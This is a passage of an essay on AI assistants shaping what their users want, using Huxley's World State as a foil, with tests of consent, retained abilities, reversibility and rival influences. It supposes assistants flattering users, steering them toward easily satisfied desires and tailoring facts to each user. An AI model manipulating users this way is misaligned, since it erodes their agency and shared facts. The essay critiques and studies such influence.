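The obvious reply to these worries is that any assistant worth having will change what people want. Piano teachers give their pupils a taste for Bach, and doctors persuade smokers to want to stop. Carroll and colleagues point out that for educational assistants and therapy chatbots, influencing people may be the whole purpose. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that influence on people's preferences is neither bad in itself nor avoidable. They cite experiments in which people came to value something more because they had chosen it, and others in which people favored a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive it than when told how many die. If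 the wording of a question can change what people want, an assistant can't avoid influencing its users.

This is right, and mathematics alone can't distinguish the teachers from the Controllers. Carroll and colleagues note that if we keep the numbers in Bob's example but change the story, the influence can look welcome. If each dose were a morning run that Bob dreaded at first and then came to love, the scores could be the same, but most of us would be glad somebody had made him go.

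One test of a new desire is whether the system would have led someone to it if it had been harder to satisfy. Good teachers often make their pupils harder to please. A music pupil who learns to hear her own mistakes may be less contented with her playing for years. The World State's changes all do the opposite, leaving people with desires that its factories and clubs can meet. Easier desires are not always worse, and a pianist who has lost the use of a hand may do well to stop wanting to play nocturnes. But if an AI assistant's users keep ending up with desires it can easily satisfy, somebody should look into how they got them.

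### Four tests

If we can't forbid influence, we need to decide which kinds are acceptable. Under most of the proposals, that depends on whether people would have agreed beforehand, whether they keep their abilities, whether they can undo the change, and whether anyone else can still reach them. Kanwal and Tran add that the requirements should be stricter for systems with more influence, so a tool someone uses once would need far less scrutiny than a companion she talks to every day.

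**Would the earlier self agree?** The World State fails this test wherever there was an earlier self to ask. Parliaments refused its institutions, and the Delta babies crawled towards the roses before they were conditioned to fear them. The test can't be applied to people conditioned as embryos, and it will barely apply to children who have AI companions from infancy.

The test is useful for adults, but we should apply it to methods more than results, because a good education often leads people to things they would never have chosen. In January, Ruth might accept a tutor who could talk her out of the nocturne with honest reasons, but refuse one who would use flattery. Carroll and colleagues admit that their model can't directly express wishes about how one's own wishes may change.

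Kanwal and Tran also propose a test of endorsement, but they ask whether the later self approves, looking back. The World State passes, since nearly everyone in it approves. It also does well on another of their conditions, that a person's momentary wants, goals, sense of identity and values should support one another. On a normal day, Lenina has less inner conflict than most of us. Kanwal and Tran are right not to rely on these two conditions alone, since the World State does well on both.

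Their other conditions are harder for Mond to meet. One limits how far and how fast a system may change people's preferences, compared with what would have happened otherwise. The World State changes them enormously compared with an ordinary childhood, although Mond would want to compare against a Hatchery childhood, and Kanwal and Tran allow that the right comparison depends on culture. Another condition is that a system must not make people's factual errors worse, which rules out burning the history books. The last is that a system unsure what someone really wants should keep her options open.

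**Does she keep her abilities?** Losing a skill isn't always a loss of power. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have satellite navigation. They think the loss matters when people need the skill to see the world accurately, to recognise what they value or to act on it. By this standard, the Epsilons lose almost everything before birth, and the Deltas are conditioned as infants to hate books. Lenina keeps her intelligence but learns not to use it on certain questions. If Ruth gives up the nocturne, she loses only a piece of music. Some of Claude's users told it that they could no longer think for themselves, which is a more serious loss.

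**Can she undo the change?** No later treatment can make up for the oxygen the lift operator missed. The slogans may be easier to undo, since Helmholtz has begun to question the ones he was taught, but the Controllers discourage anyone from trying. For AI assistants, *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) recommends outside audits for manipulation, and rights for users to contest, correct and delete what a system has learned about them and to opt out of personalisation. These are good protections, but they apply to the system's record of Ruth's tastes, and deleting that record won't bring back her interest in Chopin.

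A person who has changed may also see no reason to change back, so it would help to give people a break from a system before asking them about it. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised study that cut off people's access to Facebook before the 2018 American elections. Those who lost access followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported higher well-being. Citizens of the World State can't take such a break. Even on the Reservation, Lenina repeats the old slogans and then takes eighteen hours' worth of soma.

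**Can anyone else still reach her?** The World State fails this test too, because it keeps out nearly every rival influence. The AI market seems to do better, since people can use several assistants and have friends, books and teachers. But if every company trains its assistant to please, competition may push them all in the same direction. Kanwal and Tran mention research in which generative AI improved individuals' creative work but made the work less varied overall.

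It also matters whether people still share facts to argue about. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* suggests that assistants should adapt their tone, format and level of detail to each user, take more care on questions of value, and never adapt factual accuracy. If an assistant told each user only the facts she found agreeable, her neighbours would find it very hard to change her mind. The World State didn't need to tailor facts to each person, because it could give everyone the same comfortable story.

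### Counting abilities instead of satisfied wants

A society could pass all four tests and still trouble us. The fair version of the World State, where well-informed adults choose golf and soma and can leave, would pass them at first, but Kass would call its people contented cows. Even when the tests show that nobody cheated people into contentment, they leave open whether those people are living well.

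Economists often judge how well people are doing by what they choose to buy. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, tries to say what we should measure instead. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do a large share of the mental work people are now paid for. An AI system may influence people's choices as well as respond to them, and Ruan warns that it could become very good at satisfying wants "it helps to induce, intensify, or narrow". If so, a society's output and customer satisfaction could rise every year while its people lost control of their lives.

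Ruan proposes to measure the value of something by how much it adds to the lasting abilities of people and communities to flourish, compared with what would have happened without it. The measure also depends on who benefits, and it has thresholds below which a gain of one kind can't make up for a loss of another. The World State would score well on health and security. But its people have so little say over their own lives that they would presumably fall below any reasonable threshold for agency, and no amount of soma could make up for that.

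Mond could reply that the comparison with what would have happened otherwise favors him, because the alternative was destruction. He could also say that a list of lasting abilities is only another list of things that outsiders think are good for people, and he would have a point. Ruan deliberately offers no formula and leaves the thresholds to a legitimate public procedure. Still, under a measure of lasting abilities, a government would get no credit for teaching people to want less, which is the main thing Mond gets credit for when he counts satisfied wants.

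Ruan also suggests a different way to read the Irish experiment with a four-hour day. Besides wages, paid work gives people company, skill, status, a sense of who they are and a way to fill their time. If AI takes over much of that work, a society will need other ways to provide each of these. Mond mentions no attempt to do this in Ireland.
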